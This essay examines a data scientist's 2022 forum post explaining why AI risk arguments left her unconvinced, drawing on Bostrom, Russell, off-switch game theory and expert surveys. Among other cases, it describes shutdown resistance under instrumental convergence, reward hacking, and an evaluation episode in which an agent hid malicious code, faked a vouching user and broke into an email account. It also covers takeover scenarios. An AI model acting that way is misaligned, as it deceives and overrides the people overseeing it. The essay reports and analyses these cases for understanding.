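# Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's reasons for not being persuaded by AI risk arguments

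## The post, the standard argument, and her views before 2021

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen is a Finnish data scientist and a volunteer organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways to do good. On 17 April 2022 she published *How I failed to form views on AI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Many people in EA believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In the post she describes how she heard their argument, avoided it for some years, then read the books and took a course, and ended up unconvinced but unable to say where the argument goes wrong. The post received more than seventy comments and later won a contest for writing about community building.

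The post is therefore not a refutation. Hyvärinen advises readers who want novel arguments about AI safety to stop and read something else, and she describes herself in her forum profile as "confused about AI safety".

Hyvärinen was confused despite her technical background. She earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science, which included machine learning (ML), the practice of building software by fitting a statistical model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. From 2018 she built AI systems for a living, specialising in natural language processing, the handling of human language by software. People in her local group assumed that someone with this background would know whether to worry, but she had little contact with professional AI safety researchers. She uses "AI safety enthusiasts" mostly to mean EA members who think the subject is important and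 might make a career of it, so her complaints about how people explain the risk apply mainly to them.

### The standard argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the core of the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. With a first step about feasibility and a last one about priorities, it runs like this:

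1. People can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work, and may do so this century.
2. AGI would come to surpass humans. One proposed route is the "intelligence explosion" that Irving John Good described in 1965: a system that can improve its own intelligence gets better at improving it with every round. The end point is superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work.
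3. Intelligence does not bring human values with it. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Alignment, making an AI system pursue what people intend, is then a separate job, and a hard one, because people are bad at spelling out what they want. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things", as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*.
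4. Most goals give an agent reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off, since an agent that no longer runs cannot finish any task. This claim goes by the name of instrumental convergence.
5. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore resist correction, and would out-plan the people trying to correct it. It could kill everyone or take control for good. That makes it an existential risk (x-risk), a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.
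6. So the problem deserves priority now, before anyone builds such a system.

A sceptic can reject the argument at several steps. Steps 1 and 2 are forecasts. Steps 3 and 4 concern the relation between intelligence and goals, and someone can accept both while thinking that nobody will ever build the machine. Step 4 also assumes that the system plans towards a goal, which many statistical models do not do. Step 6 depends on a comparison with everything else people could work on, so it can be false even if the other five are true. In Hyvärinen's estimates of April 2022, most of her doubt was about step 1.

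She had accepted part of step 5 before she heard of EA. At a role-playing convention in 2016, she played a dying teenage hacker who releases a superintelligent AI after it offers to look for a cure. The organisers explained afterwards that the game was based on a real thought experiment meant to show that a smarter-than-human AI could talk its way out of any box. Hyvärinen found the experiment rather useless because she saw no reason to expect a box to hold such an AI. She was glad to think that nobody actually had to worry about it.

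### "Just statistics and programming"

Her education was mostly what kept her from worrying. In 2017 she trained a word embedding model, which turns words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. She trained it on Finnish, her mother tongue, and it seemed to understand the language although she knew how simple the model was. She also wrote a chat program that imitated her boyfriend at the time by picking phrases at random from a fixed list, whatever she typed. Talking to it felt almost like talking to a person, and anyone who has built such programs has good reason to distrust the impression that a program has a mind.

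Hyvärinen thought that people who feared a machine uprising had not learned that AI was "just statistics and programming". Politicians wanted "the AI" to speak both of Finland's national languages, but in her view there was no such thing as "the AI", only different models that each needed data, interfaces and a lot of work to turn a research finding into a product. Her professors stressed other dangers, such as models that pick up human bias from their data, military use, totalitarian surveillance, and the loss of jobs to automation. When a newspaper quoted an astronomer who gave AI a "0–10%" chance of destroying humanity, in a list that put synthetic biology at 0.01%, Hyvärinen was annoyed that the range was so wide.

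The phrase is a weaker objection to the six steps than it feels. It describes what an AI consists of, and no step requires an AI to consist of anything else. A program made of statistics can still plan better than people, and it can get in their way without having an inner life. The phrase does count against one reason for the fear, which is inferring a will from fluent output. The practical half of her training provides a stronger objection. If every model needs relevant data and patient integration, AGI is harder to reach than enthusiasts suppose, and progress beyond human level may be slow.

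### A paper she took for a list of good practice

In 2019 Hyvärinen told a philosophy student in her EA circle that she did not believe in AI risk. The student asked whether she had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and recommended the papers of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. She searched for his name and found *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote with Amodei, Olah and others. It struck her as a superficial list of things every practitioner already knew were important: good reward functions, interpretability, and data that matches the use case. She considered it philosophy because it had no mathematics in it. She also assumed that industry would solve all these problems anyway, for its own needs.

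The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Amodei and colleagues describe five problems and illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It may knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects). It may switch off its vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, although it can seldom ask who owns either (scalable oversight). It must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

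Part of her description fits. Matching the data to the use is indeed everyday ML work, and interpretability, though not one of the five, is a respectable engineering aim. But "use a good reward function" is advice only to someone who knows how to write one, and the paper's discussion of side effects is largely a record of attempts that do not quite work. Suppose a robot gets reward only for moving a box, and a vase stands in its path. The designer could penalise change by measuring the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. A robot with that penalty would also fight every change that other people make, or that happens by itself. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look had the robot stood still, but standing still is a poor baseline for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy. A third idea is to penalise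 the robot's influence over its surroundings, counted in bits of information. Then a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, pressed or not pressed. (So there is a little mathematics in it after all.)

Her lack of concern is easier to understand given how the paper presents itself. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation. They were ML researchers, several of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, writing for other ML researchers in familiar terms. The paper does not explain why anyone feared extinction. It does predict that the problems would matter more as systems gained autonomy and worked in more complex environments, whereas she expected them to go away.

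Reward hacking can be used to test the two. As the paper defines it, reward hacking happens when a system finds an easy way to maximise its formal objective that defeats the designer's purpose. Developers had examples of this early on. The discussion under the post cites 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent learned behaviour that misled its human evaluator, and a 2020 case in which a reward model (a program that stands in for the human judge) misclassified what an agent was doing.

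The problem remained in November 2026, when Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He had by then invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Field reports that he and Hinton both worry this training rewards a high score rather than real help, and she herself adds that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from the UK AI Security Institute's safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude. An agent with a challenge to complete posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the human maintainers were an obstacle, it hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and broke into a maintainer's email.

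This is one episode from one evaluation, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. It is also not purely reward hacking, and looks at least as much like the vase example, where the objective covers the task but leaves out everything around it. It does show that a leading developer with strong commercial reasons to want obedient agents had not trained the behaviour away.

Her forecast was partly right. Companies do work on the problem, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as expecting that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. I think the weak point in any forecast that industry needs will solve the problem is detection. Customers complain about failures they notice, but a successful reward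 hack raises the score the developer uses to judge the product.

Christiano's larger warning in Toronto was of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at about even if development goes on as fast as possible. This is his judgement, and other experts may well disagree. But in 2019 Hyvärinen had supposed that people who worried about AI risk did not know how industry works, and that description does not fit Christiano, whose name she had searched for.

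### Three ways of not answering

That summer she also borrowed *Superintelligence* from the library and soon gave up on it. Her first excuse for not having an opinion was that she did not know enough, since AI safety people evidently knew what was in the book and she did not. Looking back, Hyvärinen thinks she used this excuse on purpose, because it let her like the rest of EA and leave AI safety alone without contradicting herself. This conflicted with the value she puts on truthfulness, since she could have learned more by reading. By 2021 the excuse had also stopped being believable, because she had a degree in the field and several years of paid work. One acquaintance told her that they now took AI risk less seriously because she did not seem to think it important, even though she had never properly formed an opinion.

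Her second excuse was that she lacked the talent to work on the problem, even if it was important. Careers material from 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that advises people on high-impact work, helped her believe this. The people in its career stories were exceptional, and some of the advice aimed to move only ten or twenty people worldwide into a given field. A passage in a podcast episode convinced her that AI safety required a PhD from a particular group at a top university, but a computer science student from her own group took it to mean that a motivated person needs no PhD. Even if she did lack the talent, that would not have shown whether the danger was real. She dropped the excuse after noticing that the people around her who had formed views, and even built careers on them, were not much cleverer or better at mathematics than she was.

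Both of Hyvärinen's excuses relied on a theory about what "AI" meant. EA writers described AI as powerful and dangerous, but the AI she built at work was neat and very limited. She concluded that the two shared an origin but had become different things, which she labelled AI (work) and AI (EA). AI (work) needed suitable training data and algorithms, while AI (EA) seemed to need only computing power and would become superhuman once there was enough of it to simulate human brains. On this theory, her skills were irrelevant to AI (EA), she had no standing to dispute what others said about it, and she could leave it to them with a clear conscience.

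Then she saw an advertisement for an ML bootcamp where AI safety enthusiasts would spend three weeks learning things like PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The programme sounded a lot like her own daily work. Nobody would have taught them these skills if AI (EA) had nothing to do with AI (work), so she gave up the strict form of the theory. She could have learned the same thing about two years earlier from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which treats the risks as problems of ordinary ML techniques. A looser form of the theory still holds, in that two people can mean the same technology and differ, without noticing, over how much data and which future algorithms they assume.

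Her third excuse, that other problems matter more, came in two versions. In 2019 she announced at an EA meetup that AI misuse, such as military drones, was already so dangerous that she would worry about that instead of "this futuristic superintelligence stuff", and nobody objected. Public critics of the x-risk debate have since made a related case, which Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument and set out in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, it leads companies to steer public debate towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

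The Distraction Argument is a claim about how talk of x-risk affects public attention, so evidence can count against it. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in investment, for which the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also point out that more money could pay for work on both present and future harms. Hyvärinen made no such causal claim. She said only what she would worry about, which bears only on step 6. Neither her statement nor the Distraction Argument challenges steps 1 to 5. Misuse and extinction are also less separate than she suggested, because misuse is one of the two routes to extinction that Swoboda and colleagues describe. They cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers turned a system for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents.

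Hyvärinen harshly criticises her old position, saying that she took no action against misuse and did not admit that AI could also be dangerous in other ways. Once she did admit this, she still thought AI risk was overhyped, but now because other x-risks seemed far more likely. Although she was not a biologist, she reasoned that pandemics clearly happen and that surely not every laboratory puts safety first, so a deadly disease could escape from one.

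She noticed that she seemed to find x-risks likely only in fields she knew nothing about. She wondered whether some virologists privately doubted the danger from biology and kept quiet, as she did about AI, or even whether everyone who believed in an x-risk believed only in the ones they did not understand. She now thinks this second idea is clearly wrong. *Concrete Problems* is enough to refute it as a general rule, since it was written by people who knew ML well and worried about it anyway. Her own case could still be explained in two ways. Knowing a field may show a person obstacles that outsiders miss, in which case her fear of pandemics was too high, or it may limit her imagination to the tools she uses every day, in which case her fear of AI was too low. To find out which, she would have to examine an x-risk in a field where she already knew something, and that meant AI.

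## Reading Superintelligence and Human Compatible in 2021

By 2021 Hyvärinen was helping to run EA Finland and felt responsible for what she told people about the movement. AI safety came up often, and people treated her hesitation as evidence, although she had never worked out her own opinion. Besides the acquaintance who worried less because she seemed unworried, someone with no technical background found it interesting that a person who worked in AI was so sceptical. Another member complained that speculative talk about AI took attention from more important things, then added that they knew only regular programming.

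A friend outside EA, an algorithms researcher, asked Hyvärinen for books and read everything on her list, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He found Bostrom's book "a bit nuts". He thought Russell was "clearly not a madman", but could not see why Russell worried about AI when the ML professor at their university did not, and decided to stay out of it.

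Hyvärinen decided to read until she understood why so many people in EA were worried about AI. She thought the books might convince her or help her find the exact point where she disagreed. She did not want to discourage anyone from working on the danger if it was real, and she thought she might be able to spot some of the field's mistakes if it was making any.

### Superintelligence

This time she finished Bostrom's book. She told a small EA group chat that some of it was so weird that she now took AI risk much less seriously. Her complaints about unlimited technology and loose mathematics concern the argument itself. The others, about aliens, immortality, lie detectors and a very large number, mostly lowered her trust in Bostrom.

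Hyvärinen thought Bostrom believed in "essentially no limits to technological capability". He does respect the limits of physics, but he gives much less attention to the practical limits she met at work, such as missing data. It is less clear how much his argument depends on this. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on cognitive superpowers, describes a threshold of ability above which an actor could eventually colonise much of the reachable universe, provided it is patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. The threshold appears to be low enough that human intelligence would meet it. Bostrom's argument here therefore depends on the absence of opponents rather than on limitless technology, and a new AI would start out with several billion people who could oppose it.

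He can leave them out only by assuming that greater intelligence brings much greater power. The guide quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a correspondingly large gain in power. This is a sharper version of Hyvärinen's complaint, and it applies to step 5 of the standard argument, which goes from a misaligned superintelligence to catastrophe. It does not refute that step, since an AI would only need enough power to defeat the people opposing it.

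She complained that the mathematics in the technical parts used variables that were "not defined anywhere". Bostrom's short formal treatment of value learning shows what could frustrate a programmer. In it, a machine chooses the action with the highest expected value, averaged over many candidate descriptions of what is good. Each candidate is weighted by the probability that it meets a criterion, V. But V stands for whatever makes a description of value the right one, and nobody can run the program until someone specifies what that is. Hyvärinen planned to look for papers about actually putting values into an AI. The missing definition strengthens the case for danger, though, because it supports the claim that alignment is hard.

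#### Aliens and 10^58 lives

The passage she found strangest describes Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach. Bostrom hopes that other civilisations have built superintelligences with values close to ours. Human designers could give their own AI the goal of doing what those other AIs would want it to do. It would estimate what they want without having to contact them.

Hyvärinen asked in the chat whether the aliens ruined Bostrom's figure of 10^58 future lives, since she had thought the future was so valuable because there were no aliens. She later corrected herself, saying they were "multiverse aliens, not regular ones". Such aliens don't affect the figure, because Bostrom assumes only that the observable universe holds no other civilisation, and beings beyond it would not use up its matter or energy. According to *Superintelligence 8*, those resources could support at least 10^85 computational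 operations, enough for 10^58 emulated human lives at 10^27 operations each. Anyone who doubts that emulated people are possible, or that they would matter morally, needs a smaller number. But the number affects only step 6, how much priority the problem deserves, and the deaths of everyone now alive would be a strong reason for concern without it.

In her correction, she also wrote that Bostrom considered simulating all of physics, to approximate the values of the aliens' AIs, "less-ideal" but "more easily implementable". It did not sound very implementable to her, and it made even the sensible parts of the book hard for her to take seriously. A commenter named Caleb, who had accepted the arguments in *Superintelligence* almost at once, replied under *How I failed to form views on AI safety*. He agreed that the claim was ridiculous as she put it but doubted that it was Bostrom's. He thought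 the idea had more to do with considering counterfactuals than with running a simulation, though he still found it weird and abstract.

Caleb seems to be right about the wording. Both phrases appear in the abstract of a later paper, *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014), which applies them to the Hail Mary approach as a whole, in comparison with first-best solutions such as coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly). "Implementable" there refers to the designers' task of writing down a goal. The AI would have to work out what distant superintelligences want, which could still demand an absurd amount of modelling. Hyvärinen's doubt therefore still applies to the AI's task, but it concerns one backup plan.

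#### Speed for people now alive

Bostrom also surprised her by arguing that faster AI progress is better, despite the risk, from a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. She paraphrased him as saying that it is fine to turn into paper clips by accident, because you will die anyway without an AI that provides immortality.

That is a fair joke about an argument he has since worked out at length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who kept a healthy 20-year-old's annual risk of death. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy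 whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If success adds only 20 years of life, it falls to a third.

This model allows a choice only between now and never. When waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom often finds a delay worthwhile, typically of months or a few years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. His analysis leaves out future generations, aliens and digital minds, and he writes that it does not by itself imply particular policies.

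In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The simple model also counts only expected years of life, so it cannot distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest.

Hyvärinen had good reason to be startled, but the argument doesn't support her conclusion that AI risk is less serious. Bostrom accepts that the risk may be very high and asks when it is worth taking. At the end of *Superintelligence*, he makes reducing existential risk the main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", which counts future people too, so speed was not the book's overall message.

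#### Lie detectors, and what she credited

She also objected to what she described as a proposal to use lie detection to keep people from developing AI in secret. Her algorithms friend had picked out the same idea. She could follow the proposal only because she knew Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which says that some future technology would by default devastate civilisation unless states gained far stronger powers of prevention. One can reject that kind of surveillance and still think the danger is real. Bostrom himself now warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause on AI could cause a drift toward totalitarianism.

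She had some reason to let such passages affect her trust. Much of the book consists of judgements about machines that do not exist, and readers who cannot test those judgements have to rely partly on the author's sense of what is plausible. Still, trust matters least for the steps readers can check themselves, and some ML practitioners she later asked had found the same book convincing.

Hyvärinen credited Superintelligence with showing why the first solutions people think of are hard to implement. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile may paralyse their faces into a grin. If it is forbidden to touch the facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Testing the system first is not enough either, because a weak AI with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong.

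This changed how she read other material. A popular online course from her own university teaches that a superintelligent system would surely realise that people who ask for paper clips do not want the whole Earth turned into a factory. She had once been unsure how to respond to this argument, but she could now explain that it is not reassuring, because a system can understand what people meant and still pursue the goal it has.

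Even so, she told someone that she had gone from thinking of AI risk as an important problem with boring solutions to thinking of it as an unreal problem with fun ones. Coherent extrapolated volition appealed to her because it resembled social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences. She dropped it when a friend told her that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed it, no longer believed in it. She found one sentence on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, more convincing than the whole book. According to that sentence, civilisation's future may depend on "our ability to write code that works correctly on the first deploy", and working programmers know that code rarely does.

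### Human Compatible and the off switch

She liked Russell's Human Compatible far more than Superintelligence. Russell tied the risk to present-day systems such as recommendation engines, and pointed out that people already use computers so much that a strong AI on the internet could manipulate them fairly easily. The AGI he described was not godlike, but it could be superhuman simply because many human-level systems working together would exchange information much faster than people can. He explained what current systems still lacked and why deep learning would not automatically produce AGI, gave no enormous numbers, and set aside machine consciousness. She also approved of his equations, which she said "were actually math".

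Most of these are reasons to trust the book's content, but other readers gave more weight to Russell's standing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) says Russell wrote the leading AI textbook and calls the book important partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously. Hyvärinen's friend had also reacted to Russell's standing, which left the friend stuck between two professors who disagreed.

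Russell thinks nobody can prevent the creation of AGI, so people should build it to learn human preferences and serve them. The formal version is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to infer this from what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this gives a machine a reason to accept being switched off. A robot with a plan can carry it out without human oversight, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Suppose also that the person knows which is true.

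| The robot's choice | Good plan (60%) | Bad plan (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot is uncertain about the goal, and the person will use the switch only when the plan is bad, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone. By contrast, instrumental convergence, step 4 of the standard argument, gives a machine with a fixed goal a reason to disable the switch.

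The incentive weakens as the robot grows more confident. Let p be the probability it assigns to the plan being good (at least one half), and let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly. Acting is then worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e), so the robot should ask only if e is smaller than 1 − p. At 60% confidence, it should ask a person who errs less than 40% of the time. At 99%, it should act without asking anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, even though its confidence may be misplaced.

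*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any distribution of beliefs and of human irrationality, and criticises the original paper's assumptions about both as typically unrealistic. In the general case, the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

After reading Russell, Hyvärinen no longer thought AI safety was "random nonsense", and she could see meaningful ways to approach it. But it still seemed very far from practical relevance with any method she knew, because many jumps in progress would have to happen first.

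For assistance games, this was a reasonable description of 2021. Earlier researchers had solved only tiny games with fewer than twenty possible goals, in which players might collect lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) introduces a much larger one, set in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building, while an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each wrong change.

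With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its guesses early in training were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers noted that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting. In their successful method, a neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search through possible futures uses those predictions to pick an action.

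In simulation, the resulting assistant built about a quarter of the house and saved the simulated person around 65 of 245 actions. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved four or five. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

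So at least one of the jumps Hyvärinen was waiting for has happened, and it used neural networks, the technology she knew. Russell's larger aim is still far off. During training, the designers could score every block against a house plan that stated completely and exactly what the player wanted, and nobody has such a plan for human preferences in general. Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work, but sketch a version in which each chat message counts as a move and a second model judges whether the user's task is done.

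### The dispute over assistance games

Richard Ngo, who designed the AI safety course that Hyvärinen took next, commented under her post that he did not find either book very persuasive. He thought *Superintelligence* contains too little about ML to support such large claims, although it conveys the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence reasonably well, and many sceptics get stuck on those. He thought *Human Compatible* has only a couple of pages on the core of the alignment problem and does not connect ordinary ML with superintelligence. But he praised Russell's answers to bad arguments for dismissing the risk. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype* describes a chapter of these answers, including a reply to the claim that an AI will have no destructive traits unless people build them in.

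Ngo also considered assistance games far less promising than Russell claimed. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, attributed this to their different forecasts, since Ngo expected neural networks to lead to AGI and Russell expected something else to. Ngo did take that route seriously. He had cited the many analogies between neural networks and brains when asked why AGI might be possible a few weeks earlier, in the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (AXRP, 2022). The forecast matters because training a network selects for behaviour, and designers cannot simply write uncertainty about human wishes into the trained network. Shah said that if he shared Russell's expectations and had to pick an existing research programme, he would pick assistance games. He thought the point especially important with someone who also doubted that ML would lead to AGI, as Hyvärinen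 did.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, had a more basic objection. A machine in an assistance game needs a rule for turning what people do into beliefs about what they value. Habryka thought this rule was 99% of the problem, and complained that the theory treats it as a small part and then ignores it. He also raised the "grain of truth" problem. If the machine's list of possible human values does not include the real ones, more evidence can make it confident in a wrong answer. In the off-switch example, the robot would be 99% confident when it should be 60% confident.

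Shah accepted much of this but not the conclusion. He argued that someone who wants to reach the Moon and discovers the rocket equation should be excited, even though 99% of the work remains. He challenged Habryka to name an approach that solves more than 1% of the problem. Habryka listed several ideas that he thought reduced the problem more, including instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition, but admitted that none was a complete approach. Shah ranked assistance games above all of them except inner optimisation, the worry that training produces a system with goals of its own. He thought this worry mattered much less if AGI did not come from training neural networks.

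Ngo rejected both the diagnosis and the analogy. He wrote that his main objection did not depend on how people would build AGI. The rocket equation accounted for far more than 5% of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, whereas assistance games accounted for less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work of alignment. Ngo thought Russell wrote as if he had got much further. Shah replied that *Human Compatible* openly lists many unsolved problems, citing his own *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, and that an author writing for the general public need not put "probably" in every sentence. If this was Ngo's main objection, Shah said, he withdrew his claim that everything came down to neural networks. He gave the objection about a 50% chance of dooming the whole approach, but said that if there were no other objections, those odds would make the approach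 obviously worth pursuing.

The percentages are guesses about how to divide up a problem nobody has solved, but the Minecraft work gives some evidence about Habryka's box. Laidlaw and colleagues had to choose a model of how people build, and the models that assumed people act almost optimally were poor predictors. One of them finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. Combining planning with imitation of recorded human play worked best. Habryka was right that reading human behaviour is a large part of the work, but researchers were able to make progress on it, at least for houses.

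## The AGI safety course and why discussion did not settle her view

Hyvärinen had not learned from either book why other people were convinced, and the articles her friends sent her did not help much either. When she disagreed with someone, they would send a link that was supposed to explain their point, but after reading it she still disagreed and was sometimes less convinced than before. It took her "way too long" to ask her friends what they had read before they became convinced. Most said they had always known AI risk was important, which was why they had started reading about it.

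She then joined AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), the course Ngo had designed, in which small groups read and discussed a set of texts. She asked for a group with at least one person from industry but did not get one. Few of the hundreds of participants seemed to have that background, judging by their online introductions.

### What had convinced other people

On the course's chat, Hyvärinen looked for people who had learned ML before they became interested in AI safety. By her later count, she wrote to five people and four answered, three of whom fit that description. All three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply, whereas it had made her take the risk less seriously. She left out the fourth, who had become interested in AI safety first, but who later told her that they also had a good opinion of the book. She called the sample "very anecdotal".

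Asking more people on the course would not have helped much, because everyone there had chosen to study AI safety. An ML practitioner who had given up on Bostrom's book in disgust would not have been there to ask. The three answers she got show that people who know ML can find the book convincing, but not how often they do. Self-selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment before it began. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

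Those researchers took part in a survey of 2,778 authors by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so it is not rare for technical people to take the danger seriously. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty. They asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 for the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use.

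These results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Hyvärinen's remark about military drones in 2019 showed a similar concern with existing problems. More of O'Donovan's respondents worried about public misunderstanding of AI than about extinction. One complained that people fail to see current AI as "a fancy description of various statistical methods", a view much like the one Hyvärinen had held as a student.

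In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than disagreement. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found that 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, and a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Respondents who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which concerns supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

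Hyvärinen's friends cared about AI risk before they read about it. Field's survey can't show which came first for its respondents, and it included AI safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because of their work. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. About half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the term, so people can hold the idea without knowing its name.

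Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including one by Russell and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 respondents got past this stage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but Hyvärinen's experience with links had been similar.

The choice of text may matter more than Field could detect. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 ML researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by other ML researchers and gave the lowest rating to a talk popular in EA, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In written comments, some complained about philosophical approaches or asked for empirical evidence. So Hyvärinen's dislike of *Superintelligence* seems fairly typical of her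 profession, and her three correspondents seem unusual. But a reader of the study noticed that some of the better-liked pieces were also less direct about extinction, so the researchers may have liked them partly because they made a milder claim.

Long conversations may affect people's beliefs more than texts do. Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, and five or six months later about half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. These effects were self-reported and could have gone in either direction. Hyvärinen herself decided that she needed a long personal conversation.

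### Capabilities, data and terms

Her conversations with AI safety enthusiasts often went wrong before they reached a disagreement, because she could not tell what the others were assuming. When they described a hypothetical system, she wanted to know what it could do, how accurate it had to be and where its data came from. She could follow Bostrom's futuristic scenarios and her own work, but she found it very hard to think about anything in between and had "no idea how others know what assumptions hold".

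An AI's accuracy can decide whether a scenario is plausible. Suppose an AI can escape its developers' control only by getting 100 steps right in a row. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 37% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 0.6%. A system that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do far better, so a useful scenario also has to specify whether the AI can do this. Hyvärinen accepted as reasonable the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous if one is possible, and these points don't count against it. They matter for weaker systems, and she wanted someone to write down the limits of what those could do.

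The field's vocabulary gave her similar trouble. Enthusiasts would explain a term differently from how she understood it, and when she asked, they sometimes noticed that they weren't sure either. She and two friends once got lost in a debate about "mesa-optimisers", trained models with goals of their own. Ngo told her he was dropping this concept from his follow-up material. Even small differences in wording can matter a lot. The researchers in Grace's survey thought machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but would not have an even chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. Grace and her co-authors do not know why the dates are so far apart.

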